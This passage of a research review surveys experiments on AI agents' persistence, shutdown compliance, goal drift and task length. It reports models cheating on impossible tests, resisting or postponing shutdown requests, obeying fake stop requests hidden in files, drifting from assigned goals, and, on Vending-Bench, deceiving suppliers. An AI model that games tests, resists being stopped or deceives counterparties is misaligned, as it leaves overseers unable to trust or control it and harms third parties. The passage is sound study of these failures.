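In runs with strict instructions to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs whose tests contained one wrong answer, but on only 2.9% of the short problems with the same flaw. Under the same instructions, on repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Difficulty did not drive the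 cheating, which was more common on repairs whose original versions were easier.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under strict ones, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions gave agents some excuse by telling them to pass all the tests, but this explains little, because slightly stricter instructions without those words still produced rates above 85%. Wording had a smaller effect on the repairs, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

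The harness also affected how often agents cheated. In the main experiment, an agent had a fixed number of turns and received a report of the failed tests after each rejected attempt, so even an agent that had recognised the contradiction had no straightforward way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the repairs with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Much of these two models' apparent refusal to give up therefore came from the lack of a way to stop. The option to hand the task over changed Opus 4.1's behaviour much less.

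Repeated failure also contributed a little to the cheating. Allowing several attempts with feedback, instead of one, raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%. It also raised honest success on the original repairs from 80% to 83%. Repeated attempts therefore help an agent recover from mistakes, but also give it more chances to cheat on a task it should abandon.

ImpossibleBench tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so its rates may not hold for current ones. *Under Pressure* (2026) tests small language models on a different kind of impossible task, with requirements that are mathematically impossible to meet, such as finding the largest number in any list in a time that doesn't grow with the list. A model can either admit this or write a program that works only for the examples it has seen, and hidden examples detect such programs. This design removes a possible defence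 of the agents in ImpossibleBench, that a developer who supplies a test usually wants the program to pass it. However, small models are a poor guide to how the leading agents behave.

### Requests to stop before the work is done

An agent may also have to stop because someone tells it to, even when it could finish the task. Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of runs.

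The basic version of the experiment did not tell the models to put shutdown ahead of the maths. When Palisade added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade added that the models should allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when Palisade wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

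Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models had simply read their instructions as conflicting. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's, because they counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save finished answers first.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
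|---|---|
| Shutdown warning during the task, no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| Earlier instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Request to shut down only after the task is finished | 100% |

Whenever the model failed to comply despite the earlier instruction, its chain of thought mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. It often also included speculation about whether getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini showed no resistance in 500 runs with the clearest instructions. The threat of replacement made no difference, though it should have made some if the models had been trying to preserve themselves.

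This is good evidence that the models were trying to finish their work, but it doesn't fully explain Palisade's results. The clearest instructions changed both the order of priorities and the explanation of how to comply, so it is hard to say which change removed the last failures. Google DeepMind also didn't test Grok 4, the model that had kept resisting after Palisade's clarifications. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than theirs. They took this as further evidence that models are sensitive to phrasing, and warned that resistance could return in a modified test.

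In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. The reader argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would stop them from reaching their goal, and that the clearer instructions had merely outweighed that reasoning. The reader also pointed out that developers can't write a special instruction for every situation in which an unwanted action would help with a task. One of the researchers replied that the experiment gave evidence only of models avoiding shutdown to finish a particular assignment, not of a general tendency toward self-preservation. They disagree mostly about future systems. In both accounts, the model resists shutdown for the sake of an assigned task, which is excessive persistence and does not require the model to have a goal of its own.

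Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that after the clarifications, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the remaining resistance. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, likewise holds that such experiments show that resistance is possible, not that it is common. But it warns that even a firm instruction is just one more consideration for the model to weigh. Grok 4's remaining 2% rate of resistance is consistent with this.

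More recently, in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. They cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop and noted what the model did next. The recordings came from software repairs, command-line jobs and real conversations between developers and a programming agent. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8% of software repairs, 3.6% of command-line jobs and 1.4% of developer conversations.

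These rates are far below Palisade's, but the experiments differ too much to show that models have improved. Palisade's models could prevent their own shutdown and carry on with the maths. Biyani and colleagues recorded only a model's immediate response to a request and never ran the commands it proposed.

Removing the signature check made a large difference. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working. The table gives the results for the command-line jobs.

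| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
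| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When they couldn't check who had sent a request to stop, most models either obeyed fake requests or ignored real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request but stopped for most of the fake ones, whereas Qwen never stopped for a fake request but ignored almost half of the real ones. Fable 5 ignored 23% of real requests when it couldn't check them and none when it could, which suggests that it was mostly being cautious rather than stubborn. A high rate of stopping is therefore not good in itself, because an agent that stops for anyone is easy to disrupt.

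In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so suspicion doesn't explain every case. About a quarter of the failures there included a statement that the task mattered more, and others included an explanation that the work was nearly done. Some failures look like misunderstandings, since in 18.5% of the failures the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Another AI model sorted these explanations into categories, and a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

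The clearest examples of misplaced persistence involved budgets. Without the signature check, a message saying that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must stop immediately had the highest failure rate of any wording, 21% on the repairs and 31% on the command-line jobs. In the main experiment, Kimi K3 treated such a message as a deadline, writing that it needed to apply its repair quickly before the budget ran out.

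Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two AI judges rated the repair and command-line recordings as almost certainly tests, with average scores above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer conversations scored 0.79, about the same as conversations from ordinary use. Failures were also rare in the developer conversations, so recognising the test is unlikely to explain all of the good behaviour. The study did not examine whether an agent would try to prevent a request from being made, which would count as full compliance under its rules.

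### Stopping too early and too late

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both the block-stacking experiments and ImpossibleBench. It was one of the two most goal-directed models in the first, but like all the others it took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger job. In ImpossibleBench, it cheated more than Opus 4.1, which cheated on half of the repairs with contradictory tests. The same model stopped too early on a tedious task and too late on an impossible one, so it is misleading to rank models by persistence as if each had a fixed amount of it. Training a model simply to keep going might reduce its tendency to stop early but make it more likely to continue when it should stop.

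Differences in feedback may explain part of the pattern. In the world of blocks, models got no warning that one reading was too few, whereas ImpossibleBench reported a failure after every rejected attempt. An agent that relies on such signals would tend to stop without them and continue as long as it receives them, whether or not more work can help. But Claude Code and Codex missed most of PushBench's 100-item targets, even though they could use its checker to see their progress at any time and had been told to continue until they reached the target.

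## Experiments on whether agents keep the same goal over long runs

An agent persists toward a goal only if the goal stays the same. It may keep working after every setback and still end up pursuing something its user never asked for. To detect this goal drift, researchers need a task in which each action clearly serves either the original goal or a competing one, so they can judge the agent by its actions rather than by what it writes about itself.

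### A fund manager under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built a simulated stock market in which an agent manages the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The agent's *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of its context, gives it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock serves only one of these goals. In every simulated quarter, the agent receives new prices and messages, then buys and sells shares.

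Many of the messages encourage the agent to pursue the rival goal, though none contains an instruction to change its goal. For example, an agent told to cut emissions might read that more profitable competitors are pulling ahead, or receive an email arguing that higher returns would help pension funds. Once it starts buying the wrong stocks, it also sees news articles that praise the fund's strategy.

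In a harder version, the agent starts on the rival goal. The researchers instruct it in the system prompt to make money until the fund reaches a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The agent has to check the fund's size and notice for itself when to switch. The money-making phase lasts up to 64 quarters, and the researchers score the next ten.

Arike and colleagues calculate two scores, both by comparison with a baseline run in which the same model pursues the original goal undisturbed:

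$$\mathrm{GD}_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e) \qquad \mathrm{GD}_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of available money the agent invests in stocks that serve its original goal, and $\psi$ is the share of its final portfolio still held in stocks bought for the temporary goal. The subscript $b$ marks the baseline run and $e$ the test run. If an agent invests 80% of its money in low-emission stocks when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, its drift through actions is 0.2. If high-emission stocks make up 10% of its final portfolio in the baseline run and 50% in the test run, its drift through inaction is 0.4. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

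The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, running each condition 20 times. When the system prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profits, all four drifted a long way over 30 quarters of pressure. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had drift scores above 0.9, while the other two scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was to cut emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. More forceful prompts almost eliminated the drift for both goals. The profit version called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely.

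The high scores under the plain prompt may therefore reflect deference more than forgetfulness. A human fund manager told to make money, who then heard from one stakeholder after another about emissions, might reasonably conclude that the firm's priorities had changed. In the experiments, messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers train into these models.

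The forceful prompt was not enough to prevent drift when agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 quarters, even without messages pressuring it. All the models drifted more after longer phases, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little. After 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, it still put its new money into the right stocks, and its only lapse was selling slightly too few of the old ones. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell the wrong stocks than by buying them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch but kept more of the wrong ones as the temporary phase grew longer.

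### Imitation of earlier actions

The amount of text after the original instruction explains little of the drift by itself. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and drift fell sharply for almost every model.

The researchers favour a different explanation, that models imitate the patterns in their own context. By the end of a long temporary phase, the context holds dozens of examples of the agent buying high-emission stocks, and the most likely continuation is to buy or keep more of them. To test this, the researchers left the incoming messages in place but replaced all the agent's replies with meaningless strings. The more of these strings a model had in its context, the worse it did afterwards, and the models whose performance fell most tended to be the ones that had drifted most in the original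 experiment.

Most of those correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The test is also indirect, because an agent that copies gibberish can't use its trading tools and so gets the maximum drift score without having moved toward any other goal. The result does show that a long record of past behaviour can override an instruction that is still in the context.

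An agent whose goal never changes can also appear to follow it just by repeating what it did in the first few quarters. Only a task that requires a change of behaviour shows whether the agent is still following the instruction. This may be why the forceful prompt worked so well against pressure but so poorly after the goal changed.

### Drift that passes from one model to another

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran the same simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They used a forceful prompt and a score that can return to zero if the agent corrects itself. Apart from small fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 quarters of pressure.

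The researchers then had each model take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, along with its record of 30 quarters of drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift and usually made it worse. Versions that reason before acting resisted better. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to bring the portfolio back in line with it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. All the models inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, so the size of the effect could differ with another record. But the result fits the imitation hypothesis well, since bad examples affected models even when another model had produced them. It also matters for any harness that passes one agent's history to the next.

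In another experiment, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. The models that failed to switch would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only adherence to the original goal.

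To test whether models resist drift because they give the system prompt priority over later messages, the researchers gave them one goal in the system prompt and demanded the other in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, even though it had picked up drift easily. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, although they had resisted drift better in several of the other tests. Following the right instruction when two conflict seems to be a separate skill from sticking to an instruction over a long run.

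Menon and colleagues also tested a hospital emergency room scenario, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. They measured drift as the proportion of patient pairs in the wrong order. Most models held to the assigned rule, and nearly all of them recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than rebalancing a portfolio. The evidence is preliminary because each condition had only five runs. Drift is also a departure from instructions, not necessarily a change for the worse. An agent that moved a dying uninsured patient up the queue would raise its drift score.

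The goal stays in the agent's context throughout both versions of the trading simulation. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures that an overall drift score can hide. In *commitment drift*, the goal is missing from later contexts, a problem related to OpenAI's finding that models can forget instructions on long runs. In *binding drift*, the goal and the things it refers to are still present, but the model loses the connection between them. For example, an agent repairing a password program might remember that it has to fix a file but edit the wrong one of several in view. Repeating the goal would help with commitment drift but probably do little for binding drift.

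Drift is also hard to catch as it happens. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift can build up from actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end may find it only after the agent has wasted much of its effort. The paper proposes using a second agent, trained by reinforcement learning, to notice and correct drift during the run.

### A year of running a vending machine

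In the trading simulation, agents choose between two goals at every step. This makes drift easy to score, but most work isn't like that. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a single goal and a long series of easy chores. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and sends a sub-agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. Other AI models write the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines how many customers buy at each price.

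A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, usually about 25 million tokens, and ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has files and databases for notes. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the same job for five hours.

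| | Average net worth | Worst run | Part of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Results varied greatly between runs of the same model, which the averages don't show. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the stock and daily sales of each product and worked out that it sold more at weekends. In another run, it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped making sales before the run ended, and o3-mini spent long stretches just waiting for the next day.

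The breakdowns often began with a factual mistake. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model believed an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then couldn't stock the machine. It also misremembered the rules, thinking ten days without a sale meant failure. It wrote increasingly urgent emails to executives who didn't exist, declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, tried to contact the FBI. The harness prompted the model to continue whenever it replied without using a tool, so it had no way to stop even after it decided its job was over.

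Given what the model believed, closing a failing business and disputing an unexplained charge were fairly sensible ways to protect its money, so it would be a stretch to call this goal drift. A fall in net worth shows that an agent stopped pursuing its goal effectively, but not whether it lost the goal, misunderstood the situation or got stuck. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between breakdowns and the point at which the context filled up, which is some evidence against the explanation that the models ran out of memory. Models also did not always use the notes they took. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day but never reread any of them.

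The current version is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Petersson co-founded. It runs for a simulated year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs added three new models to its results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026.

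| Model | Average final balance | Margin given on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

The best models now appear to stay coherent for the whole year. The leaderboard averages five runs per model, and its error margins for these models range from 7% to 19% of the average. If one run had ended with nothing and the other four had gone equally well, the standard error alone would be 25% of the average, so the total collapses of early 2025 probably didn't occur in these runs. Still, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

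Differences among the top models are poor evidence about coherence, however, because the score also depends on business skill. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than both Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.7. In a conference talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described an earlier drop, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The drop surprised Andon Labs, which first suspected a fault in the benchmark. Petersson linked it to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of the training meant to develop business skills, though nobody has tested that explanation.

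Dishonesty can raise the score as well. All three models added in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and wrote this down as a policy. This isn't drift, because the models had instructions to make as much money as possible. A written policy of cheating suppliers is, if anything, a sign that the model pursued that goal consistently. An agent can keep its assigned goal while ignoring limits that its user would have taken for granted.

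Some models also realise that the business isn't real. Petersson quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Andon Labs has therefore also given agents real businesses, including a café in Stockholm. The café lost about $6,000, before fixed costs, in a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results seemed to improve after GPT-5.5 took over, but the publicity around the opening had also faded by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

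### Inside a model that navigates a maze

A vending-machine agent that stops selling may have lost its goal, or it may be wrong about what it has in stock. Telling these apart requires some access to the model's internal representations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to do this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download and inspect. The model sees a whole maze as text and moves one square at a time toward a marked goal. The mazes range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no inner walls to a dense network of them.

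The researchers used a standard search algorithm to find the moves that lie on a shortest route from every position, then compared them with the model's moves. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. All its moves were optimal in mazes with no inner walls, but only 67% were in mazes with the most walls. This decline looks like a limit on ability, because a model that wasn't pursuing the goal would be unlikely to do so well in easy mazes.

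They then altered the mazes without making them harder, by rotating or reflecting them or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as drifting toward one corner.

Results were more mixed in mazes with additional objects. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned during training that keys mean progress in games. If so, an association from training interfered with its pursuit of the goal in the prompt, even in runs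 of no more than 30 moves.

The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. One probe received the activations from just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

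The probe labelled around 70% of the maze's squares correctly. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares off even in the largest mazes, but it often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal and missed many walls. A simpler linear probe reached 39% accuracy in mazes where the main probe reached 76%. After the model had reasoned about its move, the main probe's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%, possibly because the model's activations by then reflected the next move more than the layout.

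These maps can be used to separate bad beliefs from weak pursuit of a goal. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. The study's plain-language summary therefore attributes many apparently poor choices to a mistaken internal picture of the maze.

That figure probably overstates how much the maps explain. Some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by luck, since in open areas two of the four directions often lead toward the goal. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less well overall than the real mazes did, which is odd if they show the layout the model was acting on. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the blur, and found that the fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, though this also makes more moves count as correct.

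Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the first move right 42% of the time before reasoning and 66% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low bar, though, because routes through a maze often continue in a straight line. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which is some evidence that the probe was not computing the route itself from the decoded positions. The activations seem to encode the next move fairly clearly and later moves only weakly.

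To test whether the model uses the information that probes can read from it, the researchers used *patching*, which means replacing activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal is somewhere else. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, at particular points in the text. The researchers had therefore used the probes to find information about the goal, but not the mechanism that turns it into action.

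The probes didn't find a desire for the goal either. The prompt states where the goal is, and a model asked only to describe the maze would presumably need to represent much of the same information. The probes also didn't compare rival goals, so the objection that several goals can fit the same behaviour still stands. The useless key might be a good place to start, since a probe could look for an internal difference between runs in which the model goes for the key and runs in which it walks past.

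The mazes also leave out much of what makes long runs difficult. Arghal and colleagues showed the model the whole maze because it did badly when parts were hidden and it had to remember what it had seen. In the partly hidden mazes, both it and GPT-5.1 retraced their steps and walked toward dead ends they had already found. Their written reasoning focused on the next step and almost never referred to earlier moves.

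## The length of task that agents can complete

The experiments described so far each tested one kind of work, such as stacking blocks or running a vending machine. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, produced the best-known measurement of agents by combining many kinds of task and estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length here means the working time a skilled human needs. METR reports the result as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate.

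### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest 66, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Most of the others are software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples.

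The researchers first timed more than 800 attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such timings.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. Most models ran in the same harness, which METR modified slightly for OpenAI's o1, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

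$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The fit determines $h$ and $\beta$ for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. For example, a model with an $h$ of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 1 should complete half of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

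The hours are human working time, not the time the agent ran. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The model may have finished them much faster. An agent that keeps repeating itself, as AutoGPT did, could run for days and still have a horizon of a few minutes.

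### Horizons from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures up to Claude Opus 4.6, except the one for Opus 4.5, which comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The figures for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

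| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |
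| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR published its newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information on that update. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, but the lengths of the added tasks are estimates.

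The rows are not perfectly comparable, because METR has changed its tasks and its calculations. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a revised suite called Time Horizon 1.1. The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error, but some estimates changed. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the older suite. In March 2026, METR also corrected its modelling, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%.

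Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles depend on the period and the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019–2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the pace might have quickened to a doubling every four months in 2024. The January 2026 release put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.4 with a doubling time of 207 days, about 10 with 3.6 months, and about 17 with 89 days. The March correction does little to resolve the disagreement, since a 20% cut is only about a third of one doubling.

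The latest models are also the hardest to measure. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's horizon was exactly 3 hours, the doubling time over the half-year between the two releases could be anywhere from about six weeks to seven months. The trend is somewhat less uncertain than this range suggests, because errors tend to affect all models in the same direction. For example, a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single value.

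A tenfold increase in time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long tasks take humans with how hard they are for AI models. Difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but it rises steadily beyond that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

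### Whether an agent has a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, where a minute is again a minute of human work. Its success rate then declines like a sample of radioactive atoms:

$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

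The 50% horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day completes half of one-day tasks and a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days without failing. This pattern would arise if tasks had many steps and failing any one ruined the whole task. Ord therefore took the model's good fit to the early data as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

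The model makes a prediction that is easy to check. Setting the success rate to 80% gives

$$\frac{t_{80}}{h} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322$$

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon should therefore have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The table adds Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord's own example, and GPT-5, for which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures.

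| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for Opus 4.5 no single half-life comes close to fitting both horizons. A half-life of 289 minutes would mean about 94% success on 27-minute tasks, rather than 80%. A half-life of 84 minutes would give 80% on those tasks, but only 9% on 289-minute tasks, rather than 50%. Success falls faster than a constant half-life predicts on short tasks and more slowly on long ones.

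An agent may become less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, perhaps because it learns about the problem or repairs its early mistakes. Ord came to hold a similar view. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord writing in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", where the hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment after succeeding so far. Zhao also cites fits by Hamilton, which use a parameter that equals 1 if the hazard rate is constant and is below 1 if it falls. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

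Zhao argues that time-horizon curves can't support this conclusion, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. An agent that never fails on half of the tasks and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the other half would complete about 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, as Opus 4.5 did. Yet its chance of failing per minute wouldn't change during any task. The failure rate would appear to fall on longer tasks only because the agent would already have failed most of the tasks it was going to fail. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

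Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish these explanations. If an agent succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks, it might have an even chance on each task, in which case two runs would both succeed a quarter of the time. Or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case two runs would both succeed half the time. Runs in METR's data agree more often than chance would predict, which points towards the second case. Zhao cites a finding by Fithian and a co-author that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

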